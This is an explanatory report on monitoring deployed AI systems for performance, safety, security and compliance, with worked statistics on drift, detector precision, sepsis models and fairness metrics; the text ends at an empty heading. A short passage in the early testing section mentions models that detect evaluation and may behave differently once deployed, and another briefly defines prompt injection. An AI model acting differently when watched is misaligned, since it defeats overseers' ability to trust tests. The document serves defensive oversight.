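# Monitoring deployed AI systems for performance, safety, security and compliance

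## The four monitoring domains and the basic terms

Monitoring an AI system means measuring it repeatedly after people have begun to use it, to decide whether to act. The organisation that runs a loan-scoring model or a customer chatbot wants to know whether the system still does its job, whether it harms anyone, whether somebody is attacking it, and whether the organisation could prove to a regulator that it followed the rules. The practice grew out of ordinary software operations. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) write that by 2008 software developers were settling on "DevOps", a way of working that combines writing software with running it and automates the checks on both. A counterpart for machine learning, MLOps, followed. Rao and colleagues add that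 these tools cover only a small part of what more advanced AI systems need.

One reason is that AI systems often fail without any visible error. A conventional program that breaks usually stops or throws an error, but a machine-learning system can stay online and return well-formed answers while the answers get worse. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, call problems that hurt users without causing an explicit software error "silent failures". An operator who watches only uptime and error counts will miss them.

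### Why testing before release is not enough

An imaginary bank puts an assistant on its website. The assistant is a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate more of it, and it answers customers' questions from the bank's own documents. It holds 100,000 conversations a day, and a later version also issues refunds. The figures in this example are also imaginary.

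Suppose one conversation in 10,000 leads the assistant to give seriously bad advice about debt. If the staff test it with 2,000 questions before launch, the chance that they never see the fault is 0.9999 to the power of 2,000, or about 82%. After launch, the same fault occurs around ten times a day.

That sum overstates what the test can show, because it treats the 2,000 questions as a fair sample of what customers will type. Developers mostly run evaluations in controlled settings, and Rao and colleagues point out that such settings leave out the many ways people interact with a system in real use. A customer may paste in a whole letter from a debt collector, or ask about two accounts at once and mix them up. Rao and colleagues also cite cases in which models detected that someone was evaluating them, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently once deployed.

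A language model's answers to the same question can also vary between runs, because the model normally picks each next word by a weighted random draw. If the assistant gets a certain question wrong in 5% of runs, a tester who asks it once has a 95% chance of seeing a correct answer and recording a pass.

The system's surroundings change too. The bank rewrites its fee schedule, the supplier replaces the model with a new version, and customers start asking about a product that did not exist at launch. Among the reasons why behaviour seen in development does not last, Naveed and colleagues list failures in the upstream services that feed a system and unexpected interactions after a change elsewhere. A supplier can change the model without the operator doing anything. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025), which sets rules for Australian government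 bodies, includes automatic model updates, and any option to switch them off, among the matters to understand before a system goes live.

Attackers are a further reason, and a mathematical result supports this. In June 2026 NIST announced a proof by Apostol Vassilev, one of its senior scientists, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. (A guardrail is a check that blocks or alters an input, an output or an action while the system runs.) The proof extends Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931: any fixed set of rules leaves some prompt that gets round it, and adding a rule to catch that prompt leaves another. It gives attackers no method for finding such prompts, and it does not rule out making them very hard to find. Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage and recover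 quickly when an attack succeeds. For the bank, a clean security test in March is therefore evidence about the attacks its testers knew at the time.

### Four kinds of failure

It helps to sort monitoring by the failure the operator is trying to catch. Performance monitoring is meant to catch a system doing its job badly, such as when the assistant quotes the wrong overdraft fee or takes a minute to reply. The natural reference for scoring an output is ground truth, meaning the correct answer or the actual outcome. Ground truth can itself be wrong, and the definition in the Australian standard, taken from the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, includes a warning that a label need not match the real-world value. Much performance monitoring also concerns drift, a change over time in the inputs, the outputs, or the relation between inputs and correct outputs.

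Safety monitoring covers harm to people. The assistant might encourage a customer in financial distress to borrow more, or help a fraudster write a convincing scam letter. Security monitoring covers attacks on the system. In a prompt injection, for instance, an attacker plants text in something the model reads so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. Security monitoring also covers data leakage, in which the system, its outputs or its logs expose information to someone with no right to it, though this can happen without an attacker.

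Compliance monitoring concerns obligations that the operator cannot show it has met. The bank may have treated a customer lawfully and still be in trouble if it cannot show which version of the assistant gave the disputed answer. To show this, it needs an audit trail, which is a protected record from which an outsider can reconstruct what the system did, under which version and on whose authority.

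A signal is something observable about a running system that bears on whether it is failing. These are the main ones in each domain.

| Domain | Failure | Main signals |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | The system does its job badly | Accuracy against ground truth; drift in inputs and outputs; fit between answers and the source documents; response time, error rate, availability |
| Safety | The system harms people | Share of outputs that a detector flags as harmful; requests for harmful help; differences in error rates between groups of people; complaints and contested decisions |
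| Security | Someone attacks the system | Suspected prompt injections; attempts to get past guardrails; sensitive data in outputs or logs; unusual patterns of access and use |
| Compliance | The operator cannot show that it met an obligation | Gaps in the audit trail; missing version or approval records; overdue tests and reviews; incidents not yet reported |

The division into four domains is a working convention that gives each failure at least one person who is looking for it. Rao and colleagues, for example, use six categories and note that these overlap. The four domains overlap too. If a stranger tricks the assistant into revealing a customer's balance, the bank has been attacked, the customer has been harmed, and the bank has probably broken data-protection law. The table lists unequal error rates under safety because of whom they hurt, but an analyst computes them from the same data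 as accuracy.

### The four domains in an official list

The Australian standard includes all four domains in a longer list. It applies both to systems that a government body builds itself and to those it buys. A body must satisfy the required criteria to meet the standard, while other criteria are only recommended. The core of the monitoring chapter is the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 38*, which has twelve required criteria, numbered 128 to 139. Criterion 130 covers performance and drift, 131 the health of the system and its infrastructure, 132 safety, 138 security and 139 compliance.

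The remaining seven criteria cover periodic retesting (128), monitoring in line with the operating procedures (129), reliability (133), human-machine collaboration (134), unintended consequences (135), transparency and explainability (136) and costs (137). Most of these fit within the four domains: reliability is part of performance, and unintended consequences are largely a matter of safety. Costs and human-machine collaboration fit less well. An assistant could be accurate, harmless, secure and lawful and still cost more than the call centre it replaced. Under criterion 134, agencies should check whether human oversight works, and according to the notes, interviews and watching people use the system may reveal more than surveys, which are cheaper. The notes on criterion 135 include checking whether certain groups of people are not using the system at all, which is easy to overlook because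 conversation logs cannot show it.

The official list has the same overlaps as the four domains. Disclosure of sensitive information comes up under safety and again under security. The level of detail is uneven, too. Security has a long set of notes on preventing data loss, down to whether the supplier may use an agency's data to improve its own products, while the entry on compliance is one sentence with no notes. (An addendum on agents, AI systems that carry out a task in several steps by calling tools, followed from the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) in June 2026.)

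The standard requires agencies to monitor safety and security, but the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 37* only recommends that they decide what should trigger an alert, how severe it is and who receives it. On a strict reading, an agency could comply by collecting safety figures that nobody has arranged to act on. *Statement 39* partly addresses this by requiring agencies to have a process for handling incidents and correcting their causes. However, that process starts once somebody has identified an incident, and an agency without alerts may identify it late.

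### From signal to response

The bank's assistant can illustrate the steps between taking a measurement and deciding to act. Suppose the bank tracks the share of conversations in which the customer asks for a human. That share is the signal. It averaged 12% in the first four weeks after launch, when staff also checked a sample of answers by hand and found them sound, so 12% is a reasonable baseline, the earlier or expected value with which the bank compares later ones. The bank sets a threshold of 15%, the value that triggers an alert.

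One Tuesday the share reaches 17%. An alert goes to the engineer on duty, who starts an investigation by reading traces. A trace is the linked record of every step taken to handle one request, including which documents the assistant retrieved. Nearly all the extra requests come from customers asking about overdrafts. The bank had published a new fee schedule on Monday, and the assistant was still quoting from the old one. In response, the team removes the old document, writes to the customers who received a wrong figure, and adds overdraft questions to the tests that every new version has to pass.

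Naveed and colleagues divide the same path into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. The "define" stage includes choosing the signal, the baseline and the threshold. It matters a good deal because the same measurement can lead to opposite conclusions under different baselines. If the bank had compared each day with the day before, it would have missed a slow decline. A share can go from 12% to 15% in a month while rising by only a tenth of a percentage point a day.

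A signal is also only indirect evidence of the failure that matters. Requests for a human might jump because of a power cut or a frightening news story about banks, even though the assistant is working perfectly. Similarly, Naveed and colleagues note that an operator can observe drift in a model's predictions without any ground truth, but that drift does not by itself establish that the predictions have got worse. This is why investigation comes before response, and why people still do much of the investigating, while software handles most of the observing, detecting and notifying.

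Some responses can be automatic. A guardrail can block an output, and the Australian standard recommends an automatic return to the last stable version for critical failures that the agency has defined in advance, with a human decision for everything else. For responses that are not automatic, operators write runbooks, which are guides prepared beforehand that name an owner, the assessment steps and the fallback. The practice comes from the engineering of large websites. In the scheme described in *AI Application Operations* (2026), a detected decline in quality triggers the runbook, and staff log each response with a link to the signal that prompted it, which helps later in judging whether the threshold was appropriate.

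### Recall, false positives and precision

Many signals in safety and security come from a detector, a program that reads each conversation and flags the suspicious ones. Three figures describe how well it works. Recall is the share of real cases that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real. When the thing it looks for is rare, a detector with high recall and a low false positive rate can still have very low precision.

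Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the bank's conversations is harmful, and the detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. Of the day's 100,000 conversations, 100 are harmful, and the detector flags 90 of them. The other 99,900 are harmless, and it flags 1% of those, or 999. The staff receive 1,089 alerts, of which 90 are real, so precision is 90 divided by 1,089, or about 8%.

In general, if p is the share of cases that are harmful, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

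precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p)).

When p is small, the second term in the denominator swamps the first. Changing one figure at a time shows what helps.

| Change to the example | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Recall rises to 100% | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| False positive rate falls to 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Harm is more common, 1 in 100 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
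| Harm is rarer, 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

Raising recall to 100% barely changes precision, while cutting false positives tenfold increases it substantially. However, most detectors produce a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which a case is flagged. Raising the threshold reduces false positives, but some real cases then fall below it, so recall drops.

Whether 8% is good enough depends on what the bank does with flagged conversations. If it cut off every one, it would turn away 999 innocent customers a day. If staff read each one for three minutes, they would spend about 54 hours a day reading. But the detector is quite useful as a first filter before a slower, better check, because a flagged conversation is about 80 times as likely to be harmful as an average one.

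The daily count of flags is a poor measure of how much harm there is. If the number of harmful conversations doubled to 200, the count would rise by only 8%, from 1,089 to 1,178. If the false positive rate instead rose from 1% to 1.1%, perhaps because customers had started using a new phrase, the count would rise slightly more, by 100 flags.

Recall is even harder to measure, because doing so requires finding the cases the detector missed. In the example, these are 10 of the 98,911 unflagged conversations. A staff member checking unflagged conversations at random would have to read nearly 10,000, on average, to find one.

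## Accuracy, drift and service health, from credit scoring to 2022

Banks were monitoring statistical models decades before machine learning reached most other businesses. A credit score turns an applicant's details into a number that ranks the risk of default, and the first scoring models date from the 1940s or earlier. By the 1990s, examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, were finding misuse. Some banks had staff who were not trained to monitor a model's performance, or computer systems that made tracking difficult. Others applied a model to products or regions it was not developed for. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) told bank managers to revalidate their models regularly, review tracking reports and act when performance deteriorated.

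The Federal Reserve and the OCC widened this to all quantitative models in April 2011 with the *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The guidance set out three core elements of validation: a review of the model's design, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis. Ongoing monitoring checked whether the model was working as intended, and whether changes in products, clients or markets called for adjusting or replacing it. Outcomes analysis compared the model's outputs with what happened. One form of it, back-testing, makes this comparison over a period not used to build the model. A bank can back-test a prediction of default within twelve months only after those twelve months have passed. Banks were to review every model at least once a year and decide in advance how much error they would accept. The regulators thought validation particularly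 important in calm economic times, when estimates of loss can become too optimistic.

On 17 April 2026 the US banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring but drops the yearly minimum. The frequency now depends on the model, the available data and how much the bank relies on the model. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for ignoring it, but they can still act on unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. On the same day, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 notice on credit scoring.

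SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agents, so it would cover the imaginary bank's loan-scoring model but not its assistant. The OCC (2026) has since published a framework for its examiners, mainly for those excluded systems, which it calls "Super Intelligence" after an executive order of October 2026. Performance monitoring is one of the framework's sixteen components. The framework bases the strength of controls more on the consequences of a failure than on how sophisticated the technology is.

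### Service health and data quality

Companies that put machine learning inside live software kept the usual measures of service health and added checks on the data. Unlike a credit model, which a bank can run overnight, a model that ranks products in an online shop has to return results while the customer waits, using data that arrives through a chain of other programs.

Latency is the time between a request and its answer. An average can hide bad cases, so operators also watch the slowest few percent. Suppose the assistant starts replying within two seconds in 99% of conversations and after a minute in the other 1%. The average wait is at most 2.6 seconds, even though 1,000 customers a day wait a minute. Availability is the share of time that the service is up. A target of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of outage in a 30-day month.

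The error rate is the share of requests that fail, so it depends on what counts as a failure. If the assistant's document search crashes and the assistant replies "Sorry, I can't help with that right now", the software may record a success. Cost is also worth monitoring. Suppliers of language models commonly charge by the token, a word or piece of a word, for both the text a model reads and the text it writes. If an update makes the assistant read eight passages per question instead of four, the bill could nearly double with no change in the error rate.

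Naveed and colleagues list data checks that include whether each field has the expected format, whether values are missing and whether they are recent. They also list a check for training-serving skew, a difference between how developers computed an input for training and how the live system computes it. If a loan model trained on annual incomes starts receiving monthly ones, it will treat every applicant's income as a twelfth of its real value, and no program will crash. Tools such as TensorFlow Data Validation learn what normal data looks like and flag departures from it.

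All of these signals are available immediately, even when no one knows whether the answers were right, and they are fairly cheap to collect.

### Accuracy, ranking and calibration

Strictly, accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct. It is a poor measure when the outcome is rare. If 3.7% of the bank's borrowers default, a program that predicts everyone will repay is 96.3% accurate but useless, because it identifies none of the defaulters.

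Analysts therefore often measure how well a model ranks cases, usually with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen borrower who defaults has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repays, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Statisticians call this ranking ability "discrimination", which here does not mean unfair treatment. A model with a good overall AUC can still make far more errors for one demographic group.

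Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of borrowers a 10% risk of default, about one in ten of them will default. A model can rank borrowers well and still be badly calibrated. If a software fault halved every predicted risk, the borrowers' ranking and the AUC would not change, but the bank would expect only half its actual losses.

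A common way to measure calibration is to fit the line

log-odds of the actual outcome = a + b × log-odds of the predicted outcome,

where the odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. Perfect calibration gives an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. If the model gives one person nine times the odds of another and the slope is 0.7, the real odds differ by a factor of 9 to the power of 0.7, or about 4.7.

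These measures suit models that predict a category or a probability. They do not apply directly to the assistant's free text, where many different answers can be acceptable.

### Three kinds of drift

Drift in the inputs means the system receives a different mix of cases, as when a bank advertises to students and more young applicants with short credit histories apply. Drift in the outputs means the mix of predictions changes, for example because more applicants land in the high-risk band. The third kind is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. For example, if interest rates rise, people with the same details as last year's borrowers may default more often. An operator can detect the first two kinds from the system's own logs, but confirming the third requires data on outcomes.

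*Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (Vaquet and Hinder, 2026) uses the common terms "virtual drift" for a change in inputs alone and "real drift" for a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Despite its name, virtual drift can also make a model less accurate. A loan model that learned mostly from salaried staff may do badly on the self-employed, so its accuracy can fall when more of them apply, even if neither group has changed its behaviour. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) introduced each kind of drift separately into standard datasets and found that both significantly reduced accuracy in nearly every test.

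### The population stability index

Credit scoring also supplied one of the most widely used measures of drift. The population stability index divides scores into bands and compares the share of cases in each band now with the share at the baseline:

index = sum over bands of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share).

Suppose 50% of the bank's applicants used to fall in the low-risk band, 30% in the middle band and 20% in the high-risk band. Now the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%.

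| Band | Expected share | Actual share | Difference | ln(actual / expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High risk | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| **Index** | | | | | **0.063** |

Analysts customarily treat an index below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.2 or 0.25 as a major shift. The bank would therefore get no warning, although its high-risk band has grown by half. If borrowers in the three bands default at rates of 1%, 4% and 10%, and the bank lends to all of them, the overall default rate rises from 3.7% to 4.6%, which is 90 more defaults per 10,000 loans.

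In a worse case, the index stays at exactly zero because its formula does not include outcomes. A large employer in the region closes, but the shares stay at 50%, 30% and 20%. The model had placed many of the employer's long-serving staff in the low-risk band, where the default rate climbs from 1% to 12%. The default rates in the other two bands do not change. The overall default rate rises from 3.7% to 9.2%, and the AUC, calculated from the three bands, falls from 0.74 to 0.44. The model now ranks borrowers slightly worse than chance.

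The index can also raise false alarms. Even if the population is stable, a small batch will differ from the baseline by chance. With a large baseline sample, chance alone produces an average index of roughly the number of bands minus one, divided by the batch size. For ten bands and a batch of 50 cases, that is 9/50, or 0.18, close to the level for a major shift. For three bands and 10,000 applicants it is 0.0002, so the index of 0.063 in the table would be far too large to be due to chance. The customary levels do not account for batch size, so a bank that uses them can get constant false alarms from a small branch and miss a real change in its national figures.

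Singh (2026) measured the false alarms in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*. The experiment simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records with 14 fields and drew each day's batch from the same data as the baseline, so every alarm was false. With ten bands per field and a warning level of 0.2, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days when batches held 50 records, on about 12 days when they held 150, on 1.6 days on average when they held 200, and on none when they held 300.

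Singh also tried the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of old and new values. It averaged less than one day of false alarms in 30 at every batch size and detected up to 90% of the days with strong drift. This is a good result, but it needs some caution because fourteen independent tests at the usual 5% level should produce at least one false alarm on about half of all days. Singh also writes that a correction for running many tests cut false alarms substantially, yet the published counts with and without it are identical. Perhaps the software had already applied a correction by default. A low false-alarm rate also doesn't guarantee that a detector works well. Another method in the comparison, maximum mean discrepancy, rarely raised a false alarm but missed almost all of the real drift.

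### When the outcome comes late or never

The surest way to check whether a model still works is to compare its predictions with outcomes, but outcomes often arrive late. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) reports on four AI systems in use at a large healthcare organisation. The shortest typical delay was one to three days, for a model that predicts transfers to intensive care, and the longest was two to eight weeks, for one that supports diagnosis in outpatient clinics.

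Some predictions can never be checked against outcomes. A bank does not learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so it can measure errors only among those it accepted. A model can also change the outcome it predicts. If an alert leads a doctor to treat a patient early and the patient stays well, the record may show the alert as a false alarm.

The bank has partial remedies. It can watch for an event that tends to precede default, such as a missed first payment, or have experts check a random sample of cases. It can also lend to a small random sample of applicants it would normally reject, which gives the cleanest evidence but costs money.

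It can also estimate performance without new outcomes, under some assumptions. One method takes the old results for each type of case and reweights them to match the new mix. The 4.6% figure above was calculated this way, from the three bands' old default rates and their new shares. The method works only if the relation between inputs and outcomes has stayed the same and the old data contain enough cases of every type that now appears.

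A second method estimates accuracy from the model's own confidence. Suppose a fraud model labels 1,000 payments as legitimate, each with 98% probability. If the model is well calibrated, about 980 of those labels are correct, and the bank can estimate this before any customer complains. The estimate is only as accurate as the model's calibration on current data.

Both methods fail when the employer closes. Reweighting still gives a default rate of 3.7% because the mix of cases has not changed. The model's probabilities also give 3.7%, but the true rate is 9.2%. Such estimates can be useful while waiting for the next set of outcomes, but they cannot replace it.

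### Sepsis alerts and other hospital models

The best-known example of a deployed model that performed worse than its developer reported is Epic Systems' sepsis model, which hundreds of US hospitals adopted. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, built the model to calculate a patient's risk of sepsis throughout the hospital stay and alert staff when the risk is high.

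*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or about 7%. The AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 reported by the developer. At an alert threshold within the developer's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays. It caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709, so recall was 33% and precision 12%. Only 183 of the cases it caught involved patients who had not received timely antibiotics, the group an alert could have helped most.

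This was a single hospital system, and results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83. Differences in how analysts count predictions may explain part of the spread. A model that updates its score all day makes many predictions per patient, so an analyst can judge each one separately or use only the patient's highest score.

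Epic released a second version in November 2022. The main technical change, described in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, is that the model now learns from each hospital's own data instead of applying the same fixed coefficients everywhere. The second version appears to rank patients much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in February 2026, covers 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. However, precision was still low, there were many alerts, and results differed considerably between institutions. A hospital can't tell from the published average where in the range its own results would fall, so the study recommends that each institution validate the model locally.

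A single test does not show how a model's performance changes over time. Kopanitsa followed four systems for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their alert thresholds. The systems predicted clinical deterioration (A), sepsis (B), diagnoses in outpatient clinics (C), and bad outcomes within 30 days of a scan (D).

| System | AUC at validation | First 6 months | Later | Calibration slope at validation | First 6 months | Later |
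|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In systems A and B, calibration slipped within months while the ranking of patients hardly changed, so a hospital that tracked only AUC would have noticed the problem late. The practical harm comes through alert thresholds. If staff respond to every patient above a 20% risk and the model's percentages have become wrong, they respond to the wrong number of patients. Early loss of calibration also undermines performance estimates based on a model's own confidence. Kopanitsa describes early loss of calibration as the general pattern, but system D fits it less well. Its AUC fell by 0.03 in the first six months, when its calibration slope was still statistically compatible with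 1.

The study also found that loss of calibration was associated with missing inputs, late data and changes in which inputs were available, such as laboratory results still pending when the model ran. Changes in patient demographics showed almost no link. Whichever one system was left out of the analysis, workflow measures explained an additional 21 to 28% of the variation in calibration, compared with 5 to 7% for measures of the patient population. These are correlations from four anonymous systems in one organisation, but they support monitoring workflow signals, which any operator can collect immediately and with little effort. For the two slower systems, these signals were available weeks before the outcomes.

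Professional advice has moved towards regular checks. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, recommends re-evaluating every AI model in clinical use at least once a year, and more often if a failure would put patients at high risk. For systems that work without a doctor, the societies want robust continuous monitoring in place before deployment. However, according to the February 2026 sepsis study, health systems commonly introduce prediction tools without validating them internally.

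The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has mostly addressed monitoring through manufacturers. In December 2024 it finalised guidance on "predetermined change control plans", in which a manufacturer applying for authorisation describes future changes to a model and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again for each one. In September 2025 the agency asked the public for practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in real use, including ways to detect drift.

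### Do drift alarms predict lost accuracy?

There is only weak evidence that drift alarms give early warning of a model getting worse, although many monitoring products treat them that way. Vaquet and Hinder summarise an earlier evaluation from 2026, in which Hinder and other colleagues measured how much drift increased models' errors. On real-world datasets the increase was only marginal. On synthetic data, changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes were clearly more harmful than changes in inputs, but this was not the case on the real data.

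Model performance and data drift can also diverge in medical imaging. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024) tested three drift detectors on chest X-rays from the period when COVID-19 appeared, a large, natural change in the inputs. Performance alone was a poor guide to whether the data had drifted, so operators who want to track both need to measure each separately.

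A common response to a drift alarm is to retrain the model, but this does not always improve predictions, even when the alarm is correct. Vaquet and Hinder tested whether better detection leads to better predictions. They generated 500 streams of 1,000 cases from each of four synthetic data sources, with one abrupt change near the middle of each stream. The models learned continuously and restarted from scratch whenever a detector raised an alarm. Detection clearly helped when the change was severe, as in a source whose labels flipped. In a source with a mild change, models that restarted after a correct alarm made more errors than models that kept learning without a restart. A higher number of false alarms was also associated with higher error in 26 of 36 combinations of data, model and detector, and with lower error in only two.

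Most deployed models do not learn continuously, so the result does not transfer directly to a bank that updates its loan model twice a year. A frozen model cannot adjust by itself, so retraining may help it more. But restarting can hurt either kind of model because it discards what the model learned from old data, most of which is still true after a mild change. Vaquet and Hinder also cite the case in which outcomes become noisier while the best decision rule stays the same. Errors go up and a detector correctly reports drift, but retraining gains nothing because there is no better rule to learn.

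Very little of this evidence comes from deployed monitors. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 78 sources present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 contain no formal evaluation, and only nine evaluate the monitoring in live production. The bank can reasonably use a drift alarm to decide where to look. If the share of high-risk applicants jumps, staff can first rule out a data fault, such as incomes arriving in the wrong unit, and then check recent repayments in the bands whose share of applicants changed.

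## Bias between groups of people, from 2016

A model can be about equally accurate for two groups of people and still make very different mistakes about them. The best-known case is COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In May 2016 the US news organisation ProPublica tested it on records from Broward County, Florida, where judges used it in deciding whom to release before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats a medium or high score as a prediction that the person will reoffend, defined as a new arrest within two years. The figures below come from ProPublica's counts for the two largest groups.

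| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 67% |
| Precision: share of people marked higher-risk who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate: share of non-reoffenders marked higher-risk | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: share of reoffenders marked low-risk | 28% | 48% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labeled Black defendants higher risk about twice as often as white defendants. But in both groups, about six in ten people with that label went on to reoffend. A rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, called the statistics faulty and concluded that they did not show racial bias in COMPAS itself.

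Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a processing mistake had raised the two-year reoffending rate in the data from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the precision figures but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the main finding stands.

### Why fairness measures conflict

Much of the gap in false positives follows from arithmetic. If p is the share of a group that reoffends, then

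false positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × p / (1 − p).

Suppose a score had the same precision (61%) and recall (63%) for both groups. If 51% of one group and 39% of the other reoffend, the formula gives false positive rates of 42% and 26%. The false positive rates could be equal only if the precision or the recall differed between the groups.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a general result for scores that are probabilities. No score can be calibrated for two groups and also balance its errors between them, unless the groups reoffend at equal rates or the score predicts perfectly. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, x the average score of people who do not reoffend, and y the average score of those who do. If the score is calibrated within the group, the group's scores add up to the number of people who reoffend,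 so (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = (1 − y) × p / (1 − p). Balanced errors require x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which is a perfect prediction for everybody.

An operator therefore has to decide which measure matters most before looking at the results. False positives matter to a defendant who could be wrongly kept in jail, and a judge reading a score needs it to mean the same thing for everyone. None of these measures can reveal bias in the records themselves. The records contain arrests, not crimes, so if the police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, the "ground truth" is biased.

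### What a monitor can compute

For the imaginary bank's loan model, the main measures look like this.

| Measure | What the bank compares between groups | Ground truth needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate ratio | Approval rate, divided by that of the group with the highest rate | No |
| False positive rate | Share of people who would repay whom the model marks as risky | Yes |
| False negative rate | Share of people who would default whom the model marks as safe | Yes |
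| Calibration | Predicted default rate against the actual one | Yes |

The bank can compute the selection rate ratio on the day it makes the decisions. But the ratio does not identify the cause of a gap, which could be a faulty input or real differences in income and debt.

The bank can't calculate the other three measures until it knows which borrowers repaid. The false positive rate is the hardest to get because it also requires outcomes for rejected applicants. The bank can check calibration among the people it accepted. If the model predicts that 4% of each of two groups will default and the actual rates are 4% and 7%, it is underestimating the risk in the second group.

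### A worked example

US employment regulators use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a selection rate ratio below 0.8 deserves scrutiny. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard as also requiring that the difference be statistically significant.

Suppose the bank approves 60% of applicants in one group and 45% in another. The ratio is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, below the line. To see whether chance could explain the gap, divide it by its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. For approval rates a and b in groups of n and m people,

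standard error = √( a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/m ).

With 100 people in each group the standard error is 0.070, so the gap of 0.15 is about 2.1 standard errors. That is just over the customary limit of 1.96, which chance alone exceeds 5% of the time. With 40 people in each group the standard error is 0.110 and the gap is only about 1.4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six. (Bommasani and colleagues use a slightly different formula, which gives 2.1 and 1.3.)

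A model may be biased even if the measured gap could be due to chance. If the true gap is 15 percentage points, a check with 40 people per group will detect it only about 27% of the time, and one with 100 per group about 57% of the time. The bank needs about 170 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. In very large samples, even a small gap can be statistically significant. With 100,000 people per group, approval rates of 60% and 59% differ by more than four standard errors, although their ratio is 0.98.

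Samples shrink quickly when a bank compares people by several characteristics at once. Say the bank gets 2,000 loan applications a month and an ethnic minority makes up 4% of them. That is 80 people, perhaps 40 of them women, with about 13 women in each of three age bands. Even with a very large comparison group, the bank would need about 86 women from one age band to have an 80% chance of detecting the 15-point gap, which would take more than six months of applications. For small groups, it may have to accept that detecting gaps takes longer and rely more on complaints and on reading individual decisions.

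Repeated checks create false alarms. Two sexes, four ethnic groups and three age bands make 24 combinations, and testing each one monthly at the 5% level would produce about 14 false alarms a year in a fair system. Statistical corrections reduce this number but cause the tests to miss some real gaps. Another option is to respond to a first alarm by testing the same group again on fresh data.

### Hiring decisions in real use

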